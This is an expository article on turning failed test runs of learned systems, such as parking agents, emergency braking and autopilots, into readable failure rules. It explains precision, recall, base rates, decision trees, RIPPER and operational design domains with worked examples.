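# Summarizing the failures of learned systems as readable rules about operating conditions

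## What a failure rule is and how its quality is measured

Engineers who test a learned system, such as a driving function, a robot's control policy or a software agent built on a language model, can easily collect more failed runs than anyone has time to study one by one. A failure rule summarizes many of these runs with a readable condition on a run's circumstances under which the system fails more often than usual, for example "the road curves and the pedestrian walks fast". Researchers in software testing, robotics and machine learning have all built algorithms that produce such rules. How good a rule is depends partly on its intended use, and a few measures help define its quality precisely.

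### From one run to a rule

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that learned to park a simulated car by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a reward. Before each run, the simulator sets 24 numbers, which fix the goal slot, the car's starting position and heading, and which slots already hold a parked car. The agent has to park without a collision, so if it hits a parked car, the run is a failure. A rule-finding algorithm receives only one row for that run, containing the 24 numbers and the label "fail".

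The recorded properties of a run are its features. Here they come from the simulator's settings, but testers can also compute a feature from those settings, such as the total curvature of a road. The pass/fail label also needs a definition. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines a test problem by four parts: the system under test, the range of possible inputs, a fitness function that scores each input, and an oracle that decides between pass and fail. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) uses a score whose sign determines the label. Zero or more is a pass, anything below zero is a failure, and lower scores mean worse failures. If testers keep only the label, they lose this information about severity and record a scraped bumper the same way as a collision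 at full speed.

A single row of the parking log explains very little, but an algorithm can search all 5,099 runs, 132 of them failures, for conditions under which failures are unusually frequent. A decision tree splits the runs with a series of questions, and each path to an end point can be read as a rule. A rule learner builds if-then statements directly, adding and pruning conditions. Subgroup discovery searches for describable groups of cases whose error rate differs from the average.

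Jodat and colleagues give a real rule of this kind for an aircraft autopilot that should bring the plane to a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. The plane does not reach the altitude in time if the pitch wheel stays at −28 or below and the throttle at 0.1 or below for the first 300 seconds, which means the pilot holds the nose down and barely opens the throttle.

### Precision, recall and the mix of test runs

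Suppose testers run a parking agent 10,000 times and 200 runs fail. The share of all runs that fail is called the base rate, here 2%. This is a realistic figure, since Xu and colleagues found 1.4% for their finished parking agent, 6.6% for a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright, and 12.8% for a driving agent. Suppose also that a rule matches 300 of the 10,000 runs, and that 150 of those failed.

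| | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule matches | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Rule does not match | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of runs matching the rule that fail, here 150 / 300 = 50%. Recall is the share of failures in the data set that match the rule, here 150 / 200 = 75%.

The rule's precision of 50% should be compared with the 2% of runs that fail overall, so the rule is 25 times better than picking runs at random. Plain accuracy would be useless here because it gives the same score to an empty rule that never predicts failure. Both rules classify 9,800 of the 10,000 runs correctly, which for the original rule means 150 failures and 9,650 passes.

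The same rule can also be tested on equal numbers of failed and passed runs, by keeping all 200 failures and drawing 200 of the 9,800 passes at random. The rule still matches 150 of the failures. It matched 150 of the 9,800 passes, or 1.53%, so it will match about 3 of the 200. Precision is now 150 / 153, or about 98%. It rose only because there are fewer passing runs for the rule to match by mistake, since the rule and the system are unchanged.

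Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, write out the general relation, as does *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of passing runs that match the rule. With r at 75% and f at 1.53%, precision is 98% at a base rate of 50%, 88% at 12.8%, and 50% at 2%. If the car then operates where only one run in a thousand fails, precision drops to just under 5%. Readers therefore need to know the mix of runs behind a reported precision to interpret it.

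A small balanced test also gives an unreliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. If about 3 of 200 passing runs are expected to match the rule, chance could easily produce 1 or even 7 matches. Precision on the balanced test would then be 99% or 96%, a difference few readers would care about. For the original 10,000 runs, those two results imply precisions of 75% and 30%.

Huang and colleagues measured how large the error can get in a financial setting. Their detector scanned a price series for sudden moves to find official economic announcements, and they could check each hit against the official dates. Its precision averaged 95.5% across two pools of candidate moments, one in which all were real announcements and one in which 82% were. In a third pool, where about 10% were real, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula had predicted.

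Some work on rules also uses near-balanced data sets. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), which covers rules that link a neural network's internal values to visual features of an image, gives an example of a rule with 98.94% precision and 72.5% recall. The test set has 4,000 images with the feature and 3,203 without. If only 2% of images had the feature, the same rule's precision would be about 60%. The precision of a weaker rule from the same example would fall from 83.27% to below 8%.

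Testers have good reasons to skew the mix of passing and failing tests. Failures can be rare and runs can take a lot of resources, so search-based testing uses an optimizer to pick new tests that are more likely to fail. Learning algorithms also tend to do badly when one class is scarce, so Jodat and colleagues generated extra tests of the rarer class before training. They then measured their rules on randomly generated inputs, where precision averaged 72% and recall 88%. This seems sounder than measuring them on the skewed tests, although random inputs within the allowed ranges still differ from the inputs pilots produce.

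The formula gives the right precision for a new mix of failures and passes only if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. They may change if the failures or passes in the new mix differ in kind. By Huang and colleagues' counts, recall was 90% in one pool and about 66% in another.

Precision and recall also tend to trade off against each other. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives a simple example, a one-threshold rule for an agent that must reach various goals. The rule predicts failure when a goal's "local support", a score computed from the goal's neighborhood, is at or below the threshold. With the threshold at zero, every goal the rule flagged was one the agent reached less than 25% of the time, but the rule missed many other such goals. A higher threshold typically caught more of them but also produced more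 false alarms.

Faithfulness is how closely a rule agrees with what the system does on new runs. An algorithm with enough features to choose from will find some condition that fits the old failures by chance, so precision and recall are evidence of faithfulness only when testers compute them on runs the algorithm has not seen. The system can also change after its failures are recorded. Xu and colleagues started from logs of the agent's training and reran 4,547 of the parking configurations with the finished agent. More than half of the recorded failures (71) now passed, and 20 recorded passes now failed. A rule fitted to the log would therefore partly describe earlier versions of the agent instead of the finished one.

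### Failures nobody found

Recall counts only the failures that testing found. In the worked example, the 75% is a share of the 200 failures in the table. Suppose nobody tested the parking agent at night, and half of its failures in service happen at night. If the rule matches none of the night failures, it accounts for about 38% of all failures, while its recall on the test data is still 75%. The 38% measures completeness, the share of all the system's failures, found in testing or not, that the rules account for.

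High recall can also result from narrow testing. If 150 of the 200 failures are small variations on one bad maneuver, a rule for that maneuver has 75% recall but covers only one problem. Search-based testing is prone to this because an optimizer that starts from known failures may keep returning to them. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that the failures found should spread over the whole failing area rather than cluster in one part. To guard against clustering, Xu and colleagues count a failure as new only if its configuration differs from every failure in the training log. They then group the new failures by how the run unfolded, to see whether the behavior differs too.

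Missing features cause a similar gap. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) consider it practically impossible to identify every property of the world that matters to a driving system. They give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection data sets, so a detector would generally mistake the rider for a pedestrian. A table with a column for pedestrians but none for scooters cannot yield a rule about scooters, however many runs it contains.

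Testers can't compute completeness directly, because that would require counting failures nobody has seen, but they can estimate how often new kinds of failure still appear. For robot policies, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) calls it practically infeasible to enumerate every possible failure scenario. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, put an upper bound on the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure not seen so far. They tried this on about 5,000 logged sessions of coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 categories. The true probability started at around 15% and fell slowly to below 10% over 3,000 sampled sessions. This probability depends on how finely failures are divided into kinds. It also doesn't account for how harmful a failure is, and a very rare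 but very harmful failure can be missing from any sample of practical size.

### Debugging, prediction and operating limits

An engineer who is debugging wants to know why runs fail. *Accelerating System-Level Debug Using Rule Learning and Subgroup Discovery Techniques* (2022) starts from 200 failing and 247 passing tests and splits the failures into groups that are likely to share a root cause. The near-even mix does no harm for this purpose, because the engineer needs a contrast between failing and passing runs and will not use the precision to make forecasts.

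For this purpose, a rule gives engineers something to investigate, but they may find nothing that needs repair. When Jodat and colleagues checked their autopilot rule against the aircraft's handbook, they found that a climb requires a high enough throttle setting and a nose that does not point down. The tests matching the rule had failed because their inputs did not meet these requirements, so the failures revealed no fault in the autopilot.

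The same rule has to meet a higher standard when it is used to predict failures. *How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (2025) uses one decision tree both to locate a fault in a program and to classify unseen inputs. A runtime monitor checks conditions during operation and warns or hands over control. Its precision is the share of its warnings that are justified, which depends on the base rate of failure in service. At one failure per thousand runs, the parking rule would produce about 153 false alarms and 7 or 8 correct warnings in 10,000 runs. That may be acceptable if a warning only makes the car slow down for a moment, but unworkable if a person has to respond each time. The features also have to be available early enough to act on. The speed at the moment of impact may help someone who is debugging, but it is known too late for a monitor to use.

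The most demanding use of a rule is to declare where a system may operate. The declared conditions are usually called an operational design domain, or ODD. The car industry commonly uses the definition in *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. *J3016* defines an ODD as the set of conditions for which a driving system or one of its functions was specifically designed. The conditions can concern weather, place, time of day, or things that must be present on the road or absent from it. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, treats an ODD as a subset of everything vehicles could encounter, which engineers specify with a finite list of statements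 such as "on motorways" and "up to 60 km/h".

Those statements describe where the system should work, while a failure rule describes where it tends to fail, and negating the rule does not produce an ODD. In the parking example, forbidding every situation that the rule matches leaves 9,700 runs with 50 failures, which lowers the failure rate from 2% to about 0.5%. It also excludes 150 runs in which the agent passed. The permitted region still contains those 50 known failures, along with every untested situation that the rule does not match. A list of known failures gives no way to tell these untested situations apart from the ones in which the agent passed.

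An ODD needs evidence for the conditions it includes, and somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. For driving models exposed to sensor noise, *When and How Severely* (2026) proposes a separate noise limit for each scenario, with a confidence interval, and a ceiling on the share of severe outcomes. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the automotive safety standard ISO 21448 also requires evidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable.

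Failure rules can still help engineers draw the boundary of the ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an ODD can contain regions where the training data were sparse or the model learned badly, for instance around a rare traffic sign. If a rule describes such a region well, engineers can exclude that region or collect more data there. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains, in the terms of ISO 21448, that a test exposing the problem lets engineers move the scenario from "unknown/unsafe" to "known/unsafe", but that they must still develop a mitigation before counting it as safe.

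## Automatic emergency braking: decision trees over crash conditions

An automatic emergency braking system detects pedestrians in front of a car and applies the brakes if a collision is close. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues worked with the Luxembourg company IEE to test one such industrial system in a simulator. They wanted to find individual crashes and to describe the conditions that make crashes likely. They described these conditions with decision trees, which they regrew several times during testing so that each tree could guide the next tests.

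### The scenarios and the definition of a failure

Nine variables describe a scenario. Four of them stay fixed during a simulation: precipitation, fog, visibility and the shape of the road, which can be straight, ramped, or curved with a radius of 5 to 40 m. The other five are the car's initial speed (1 to 90 km/h), the pedestrian's speed (1 to 18 km/h), the two coordinates of the pedestrian's starting point, and the pedestrian's heading. The four fixed variables alone allow 11,242 combinations. A simulation took 1.2 minutes on average, so running each combination once, with a single choice of the other five variables, would have taken more than nine days.

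Ben Abdessalem and colleagues called a scenario critical if three things happened in it:

- the pedestrian came within 50 cm of the car's field of view, the cone-shaped area that its sensor covers;
- the system detected a pedestrian with a certainty above 0.5;
- the car hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

The thresholds came from the system's specification, and they leave out some severe crashes. If the camera never recognizes a pedestrian and the car hits them at 60 km/h, the scenario counts as non-critical. Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, explain that the 2018 study attributed such cases to the object detection component and looked instead for cases in which the system detected the pedestrian but still failed to avoid the collision. A rule fitted to these labels therefore cannot describe missed pedestrians, and a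 scenario labeled "non-critical" may still be dangerous. The exclusion of missed detections might also be why neither of the two published trees contains a question about fog or rain.

### Search, label, grow a tree, search again

The algorithm, NSGAII-DT, combines a widely used genetic search method, NSGA-II, with decision trees. It works in a loop:

1. The genetic search simulates 100 varied scenarios and scores each on how close the pedestrian came to the field of view, how certain the detection was and how fast the car was going at impact. It prefers scenarios that no other scenario equals on all three scores and beats on at least one. It then creates new scenarios by mixing the values of two good ones and making small random changes, and repeats this for five generations.
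2. The algorithm labels every scenario simulated so far as critical or non-critical. This takes no new simulations.
3. A standard tree-growing method called CART (Classification and Regression Trees) fits a decision tree to all the labeled scenarios.
4. Each end point of the tree, or leaf, becomes a critical region if more than half of its scenarios are critical. The genetic search starts again inside each critical region, using the scenarios already there, and new scenarios have to stay within the region's limits. Leaves that are at least 95% critical get no further search, because there is little left to learn about them.

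The loop then returns to labeling. In 24 hours it produced between five and seven trees.

### How a tree picks its questions

CART compares possible yes/no questions, each about a single variable, and picks the one that leaves the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. Its usual measure of uniformity is Gini impurity. For a group in which a share p of the scenarios is critical, this is

impurity = 2 × p × (1 − p)

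The impurity equals the chance that two random draws from the group have different labels. It is 0 if all scenarios have the same label and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the group is evenly mixed.

The first published tree starts with 1,200 scenarios, 21% of them critical, so its impurity is 2 × 0.21 × 0.79, or about 0.33. The first question is about the shape of the road. It puts 564 scenarios on curves with a radius of 10 to 40 m in one group, where 41% are critical and the impurity is 0.48. The other group contains 636 scenarios on straight roads, ramps and the tightest curves (5 m). Only 2% of these are critical, and the impurity is 0.04. The average, weighted by group size, is

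(564 / 1,200) × 0.48 + (636 / 1,200) × 0.04 ≈ 0.25

The question therefore lowers the impurity from about 0.33 to 0.25, and CART picks the question with the largest drop. Counting classification errors instead would show no improvement. Most scenarios in both groups are still non-critical, so a tree that gives each group its majority label would make as many mistakes as before. Gini impurity falls because the split moves more than nine in ten of the critical scenarios into one group.

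CART then splits each group in the same way. Two more questions, about the pedestrian's heading and speed, narrow the 564 scenarios to 412, of which 51% are critical, and then to 230, of which 69% are critical. The answers along this path give the rule for what the study calls region A: the road curves with a radius of 10 to 40 m, the pedestrian moves at 7.2 km/h or more, and their heading is below 218.6°. To keep the tree from fitting chance patterns, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did not let it split groups smaller than 10% of the data.

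The rule's precision on these scenarios is 69%, compared with a base rate of 21%. Region A contains about 159 critical scenarios (0.69 × 230) out of about 252 in total (0.21 × 1,200), so the rule's recall is 63%. Most of the critical scenarios that the rule misses are also on curves of 10 to 40 m, in two leaves where 28% and 16% of scenarios are critical. About 13 are on the other roads.

The simulation allowed different starting points and headings on different roads. The pedestrian's heading was between 40° and 160° on straight roads and ramps, and between 120° and 250° on curves. The two groups therefore differ in how the pedestrian approached the car as well as in road shape, and the tree alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

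### What guided search does to the percentages

Suppose a leaf contains 100 scenarios, 60 of them critical. The genetic search breeds new scenarios mainly from the worst crashes, so perhaps 90 of the next 100 in the leaf are critical. The share of critical scenarios in the leaf rises from 60% to 75%, although nothing about the car or the region has changed.

The search also affects how many scenarios come from each part of the input space. The table compares the first published tree with one from the same study grown after more rounds of search. Precision and recall are calculated from the published counts, with all of a tree's critical regions treated as one rule.

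| | First tree | Later tree |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 1,200 | 3,367 |
| Share of scenarios that are critical | 21% | 42% |
| Number of critical regions | 1 | 3 |
| Precision | 69% | 71% |
| Recall | 63% | 72% |
| Share of the input space inside the regions | 25% | about 8% |
| Share of the scenarios inside the regions | 19% | 43% |

In the later tree, 43% of the scenarios come from the three regions, which cover about 8% of the input space. This concentration helps find crashes, but it makes the overall critical share of 42% hard to interpret. Inside the regions 71% of the scenarios are critical, compared with about 21% outside. If the scenarios were spread evenly within each of these two parts, the critical share of the whole input space would be roughly 0.08 × 71% + 0.92 × 21% = 25%. Even this is probably too high, because earlier rounds of search had also concentrated on crashes outside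 the three regions.

These figures are not probabilities of a crash on the road, because every scenario contains a pedestrian and the speeds, weather and road shapes come from ranges set for testing, which don't reflect how often drivers meet them. Engineers can use a leaf that is 83% critical, the highest figure in the later tree, to decide which conditions to investigate. To estimate how often the system would fail under those conditions in traffic, they would need a new sample of scenarios in realistic proportions, for the base-rate reasons explained earlier.

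### How much the trees helped

In a 2018 study, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran NSGAII-DT and plain NSGA-II 15 times each, for 24 hours per run. NSGAII-DT found 731 distinct critical scenarios in total, 78% more than the 411 NSGA-II found. It also produced a better spread of solutions. Nejati and colleagues later tried the algorithm on an automated valet parking system, where it found 1,733 distinct critical scenarios, compared with 639 for NSGA-II, but did not produce a better spread of solutions.

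These are counts of scenarios, many of which may show the same problem. The 2018 study treated two scenarios as distinct if they differed in just one fixed variable, such as the fog level, or by a significant margin in a speed, position or heading. Nejati and colleagues point out that moving the pedestrian slightly to one side can produce essentially the same failure. They also acknowledge that some of the 2018 failures were invalid, for example because the pedestrian had walked into the side of the car. If such cases are common in a region, the rule for that region partly describes a flaw in the definition of failure.

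The evidence for the regions is weaker than the evidence for the search. From the first trees to the last, the average size of a critical region fell from 17.2% of the input space to 3.5%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 77% and recall from 50% to 89%. But these figures come from the same scenarios used to grow the trees, so they do not measure faithfulness. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues saw no need for separate test data because they did not use the trees to make predictions.

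This is reasonable as long as a tree only guides the search, since the next simulations soon reveal its errors. It is less convincing when engineers are meant to rely on the tree's description. Simulating 200 new random scenarios would have taken about four hours and shown whether the regions were accurate.

Two of the trees also disagree, which is a specific reason to want that check. The rule for region A covers fast pedestrians with headings below 218.6°. A tree that the researchers later showed to engineers has one region for fast pedestrians with headings between 240° and 250°, and another for slow pedestrians with any heading that the simulation allowed on curves. The two trees' heading ranges for fast pedestrians do not overlap. The later regions also require a car speed above 36 km/h, which may account for part of the difference, but someone who read only one tree would get a different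 idea of which pedestrians are in danger than someone who read only the other.

### What the engineers made of the rules

Three senior engineers at IEE discussed the regions with the researchers in two two-hour meetings. One of the engineers had worked on the study, and the other two had not. The researchers chose the tree with the best fit and drew each of its three regions as a diagram, without showing the tree itself.

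The engineers found the conditions understandable and said they matched their intuition. On a curve, a pedestrian enters the camera's view late, which leaves little time to brake. The engineers suggested that a camera with a wider field of view, or a second camera, might help, and that the car could warn drivers to slow down on curved roads in residential areas.

The most concrete benefit of the readable rules was that they helped the team find a labeling error. Early results surprised the team because they did not identify curved roads as critical. The team traced this to an error in the system's time-to-collision output, which had caused some scenarios with real collisions to be labeled "non-critical". The readable rule helped because people could compare it with what they already knew. The engineers' agreement with the final regions is weaker evidence, since a rule can sound plausible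 and still be wrong about new scenarios.

The regions also do not distinguish failures that a better system would avoid from crashes that no system could prevent. A fast car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out a few meters ahead, however well its software works. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues accept that some critical scenarios are physically unavoidable and propose driver warnings for them.

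For emergency braking, these rules can support warnings but are of little use for setting operating limits. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) note in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* that SAE's classification of driving automation excludes emergency braking because it intervenes only briefly. Switching emergency braking off wherever a failure rule applies would usually be a mistake, since braking late can still reduce the impact speed. For a system that drives the car continuously, engineers could use a similar rule to exclude certain curves from the ODD or lower the permitted speed on them.

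### Driving tests since then

Later methods still use earlier test results to choose new tests, but several have replaced the single readable tree, partly because of the shape of its regions. Each question in a CART tree concerns one variable, so each region is a box with straight sides. A box drawn around a slanted or curved cluster of failures also includes passing scenarios and untested space. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (Sorokin, 2024) uses a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. On a valet parking system, the search it guided found an average of 93 distinct failures, compared with 69 for NSGAII-DT and 28 for random search. However, a curved boundary in several dimensions does not translate into a short rule.

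The labels also depend on the simulator. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software Autoware Mini in two simulators. In one scenario, the car has to brake for a crossing pedestrian, and a run fails if the car comes too close while still moving. The detailed simulator models the car's sensor and physics, while the simple one gives the software the true position of every obstacle. Across this scenario and one in which another car cuts in, the simulators agreed on 78.5% of runs, mostly ones that passed. Disagreements were concentrated in the safety-critical runs, and the simple simulator more often missed a failure than reported a false one.

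In the pedestrian scenario, searching only in the simple simulator found about 17 failures per three-hour run that the detailed simulator confirmed, while searching only in the detailed one found 76. Sorokin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict where the two simulators would agree. They found 247 failures by using the simple simulator in those cases and the detailed one elsewhere. The classifier looks up the most similar past scenarios and yields no readable rule. But the result also matters for decision trees, because a tree trained on labels from one simulator, as in the 2018 study, may partly describe that simulator rather than the system under test.

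To address the concentration of tests around known failures, *DiCriTest* (2025) divides the range of each variable into intervals, which cuts the input space into small cells. It computes the share of critical tests in each cell, then sends new tests to the neighbors of critical cells and to untested cells. A share computed within a small cell depends less on how many tests the search ran there, and the empty cells show which conditions are untested. With many variables, though, there are so many cells that most will stay empty.

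*Dynasto* (2026) addresses the invalid and repeated failures that Nejati and colleagues criticized. It checks that each failure is valid, removes near-duplicates, and groups the rest by the events that led up to them, such as another car cutting in or braking. A rule fitted to one group should be easier to interpret than one fitted to all crashes at once.

Decision trees are still used to produce other kinds of rule. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) compare two versions of a driving system to find out what an update has changed. They grow many trees, turn every path into a rule, and fit a linear model that discards most of the rules and weights the rest. To illustrate, they give a rule that adds 2.5 to the expected difference between the versions when the car drives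 faster than 70 km/h in fog. Their search for test scenarios penalizes those too far from scenarios recorded while the system was running, so that the rules describe more realistic conditions than an unconstrained search would produce. These recordings come from simulation, so the method still does not provide crash rates for real traffic.

Later work has also used more kinds of features. The 2018 trees used only a scenario's settings, which are known before it starts. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a lane-keeping system, the shape of the road and the car's behavior together predict failures better than either does alone. However, rules that use speed or steering during the run cannot help choose tests in advance. The precision figures also come from a sample of 6,122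 tests, selected from more than 32,000 so that half were failures.

A language model can now write the explanation instead. In *Bug2Scenario* (2026), the model receives the data from a failed run and names the objects involved, the interactions that may have caused the failure, and the conditions to keep when generating similar tests. The explanation can include details that nobody had defined as variables. Unlike a leaf of a decision tree, it does not come with a count of matching runs. The method treats it as a candidate explanation, and the prompt requires the model to state its uncertainty.

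## Aircraft autopilots and field robots: learned if-then rules

A rule learner can describe only the failures and treat every other test as a pass. This often gives a shorter description than a decision tree, which has to sort every test into a leaf. Jodat and colleagues used a rule learner called RIPPER for the autopilot that has to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. Decision trees produced 40% more rules on their data. The autopilot is conventional control software without a neural network, so only the rules are learned.

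### How RIPPER builds a rule

*Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) introduced RIPPER (Repeated Incremental Pruning to Produce Error Reduction). RIPPER starts with the rarer outcome, usually failure, and randomly splits the tests into a growing set (two thirds) and a pruning set (one third). The table shows 15 made-up autopilot tests. A negative pitch-wheel value points the nose down.

| Test | Set | Throttle | Pitch wheel | Turn knob | Result |
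|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growing | 0.05 | 12 | 5 | Fail |
| 2 | Growing | 0.10 | 4 | 10 | Fail |
| 3 | Growing | 0.08 | 15 | 0 | Fail |
| 4 | Growing | 0.06 | 13 | 25 | Pass |
| 5 | Growing | 0.70 | −22 | 10 | Fail |
| 6 | Growing | 0.50 | 8 | 5 | Pass |
| 7 | Growing | 0.60 | 10 | 10 | Pass |
| 8 | Growing | 0.80 | 3 | 10 | Pass |
| 9 | Growing | 0.90 | 14 | 0 | Pass |
| 10 | Growing | 0.40 | 5 | 15 | Pass |
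| 11 | Pruning | 0.04 | 14 | 5 | Fail |
| 12 | Pruning | 0.09 | 11 | 8 | Pass |
| 13 | Pruning | 0.07 | 9 | 20 | Fail |
| 14 | Pruning | 0.10 | 6 | 30 | Fail |
| 15 | Pruning | 0.65 | 12 | 15 | Pass |

The first rule starts without conditions, so it matches all ten growing tests, four of which fail. RIPPER tries every threshold on every feature and scores each possible condition by

gain = F × log₂(precision after / precision before)

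where F is the number of failures that the rule still matches. "Throttle at 0.10 or below" matches three failures and one pass. It raises precision from 40% to 75%, for a gain of 3 × log₂(0.75 / 0.40) ≈ 2.7. "Pitch wheel at −22 or below" has perfect precision but matches only one failure, so its gain is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.40) ≈ 1.3. RIPPER picks the throttle condition.

The rule still matches test 4, which passed, so RIPPER looks for a second condition. Test 4 has a high turn-knob setting, so "turn knob at 10 or below" excludes it and keeps all three failures. The rule now makes no mistakes on the growing set, so RIPPER stops growing it.

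RIPPER then checks the rule on the pruning set. With both conditions, the rule matches test 11, which failed, and test 12, which passed, so its precision is 50%. Without the turn-knob condition, it matches tests 11 to 14, three of which failed, so its precision rises to 75%. RIPPER therefore deletes the condition, which had only fitted a coincidence in the growing set.

The finished rule is "throttle at 0.10 or below". RIPPER removes all eight tests that match it, including the two passes, and starts again on the other seven. The only failure left is test 5, in which the nose points down. RIPPER could still grow a rule from this one failure, but the evidence for it would be very weak. The loop ends when no failures are left or when new rules become too inaccurate. RapidMiner's *Rule Induction*, which uses a similar learner, stops once the error rate exceeds 50%. RIPPER also checks whether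 revising its finished rules would improve them.

RIPPER removes the tests that each rule matches before it fits the next one, so a later rule's precision on the full set of tests may differ from its precision on the tests it was fitted to.

Pruning each rule immediately also saves time. An older method first grew a complete set of overfitted rules and then simplified it. Its running time could grow with the fourth power of the number of examples, so doubling the data could make it take 16 times as long. RIPPER's running time grows almost in proportion to the number of examples. On 22 of 37 benchmark problems, RIPPER's error rate was no higher than that of C4.5rules, a standard method that derives rules from decision trees.

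### Spurious failures

The rule from the made-up table, like the nose-down, low-throttle rule described earlier, does not reveal a fault in the autopilot. Jodat and colleagues call the failures that these rules describe spurious, meaning that the test input violates an assumption about the conditions in which the system must work.

To find spurious failures, the researchers kept only rules whose matching tests in the generated data had all failed. This left 56 rules for three autopilot requirements. Using the aircraft's handbook, they confirmed that 47 of these described spurious failures. They did not know whether the other nine came from real faults or from assumptions they could not confirm. Perfect precision does not distinguish the two, because a serious bug can also make every matching test fail. Those nine rules are a good place for engineers to start looking for bugs.

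The same study tested software that divides an internet connection among eight priority classes of traffic. One rule predicts unacceptable call quality when classes 5, 6 and 7 together carry more than 75% of their combined maximum. A network engineer with over 25 years of experience approved this rule and six others. The other six matched the engineer's expectations, but this one was a rule the engineer could not have come up with. It led to a check of the source code, which showed that these three classes have priority over the rest. Operators can use the rule as a traffic limit, but staying below the limit does not guarantee good quality.

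RIPPER could find this rule only because the researchers had supplied the sum as a feature. They tried the individual classes and all 247 possible sums, then kept the two options with accuracy above 80%.

They also left out the autopilot's on/off switch and the target altitude. The requirement applies only while the autopilot is on, so a test with it off would pass trivially, and including the switch could produce the useless rule that failures require the autopilot to be on. They excluded the target altitude because the autopilot should reach any altitude in the permitted range. This makes sense in a search for spurious failures, since a permitted target is not an invalid input, but it is riskier in a search for real faults. If the software failed only for targets above 3,000 m, for example, RIPPER could not discover this from a table without the target altitude.

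### Choosing tests near the boundary

An autopilot run takes about half a minute and a network run about 4.5 minutes, so testers want each run to improve the rules as much as possible. Jodat and colleagues used 16 requirements to compare several ways of choosing tests. Three were for the autopilot, 12 for smaller flight-control models from the same Lockheed Martin benchmark, and one for the network software.

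The simplest strategy, random search, spreads tests across the input space. Two other strategies estimate the boundary between passing and failing tests and then sample near it. One fits a regression tree, which predicts a test's score rather than pass or fail. It picks the two leaves with average scores closest to zero, one above and one below, and samples new values within 5% of the thresholds on the paths to those leaves. The other uses logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary through the input space.

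A fourth strategy uses surrogates, which are fast models that predict a test's score without running the simulator. Suppose a surrogate predicts a score of 8 and its typical error is 2. The true score is probably between 6 and 10, so the algorithm records a pass and skips the simulation. If the prediction is −1, the score could be between −3 and 1, so the algorithm runs the simulation. Most simulator time therefore goes to tests near the boundary between passing and failing, while the surrogate labels the clearer cases. The researchers trained seven kinds of surrogate and always used the one with the lowest current error. On the 12 smaller requirements, about 1.4% of the labels in the resulting data were wrong.

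| Strategy | Precision of the rules | Recall of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 72% | 88% |
| Boundary search with a regression tree | 64% | 85% |
| Boundary search with logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| Random search | 57% | 83% |

The rules learned with surrogates classified 83% of new random tests correctly and were significantly more accurate than those from random search on 14 of the 16 requirements. The choice of tests affected precision much more than recall, so better tests mainly reduced false alarms.

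Half of the budget went to an initial set of tests, run before the surrogates came into use. None of the 47 confirmed autopilot rules could be learned from that set alone. The later tests were therefore needed to learn these rules, but this result does not isolate the effect of the surrogates, because the initial set was also smaller than the full set of tests.

### Faults that depend on two inputs at once

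Supplying every useful combination of inputs by hand becomes impractical when a robot's messages contain thousands of fields. *Active Learning Omnivariate Decision Trees for Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that crashes when an array is too big for memory, that is, when width × height exceeds a limit. If the limit is 1,000,000, the program crashes at heights above 500 when the width is 2,000, but only at heights above 2,000 when the width is 500. An ordinary decision tree divides the inputs into boxes, so it can only approximate this curved boundary with a staircase. Each extra step makes the tree harder to read, and the tree still doesn't show that the crash depends on the product of width and height.

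Their method, ALO-Trees, lets a tree ask about two variables at once. Besides ordinary thresholds, a question can check:

- whether a weighted sum or a product of two fields is below a limit or equal to a particular value;
- whether two fields are equal, either exactly enough or after rounding to whole numbers;
- whether a field equals a particular value, is infinite, or contains the special code for "not a number".

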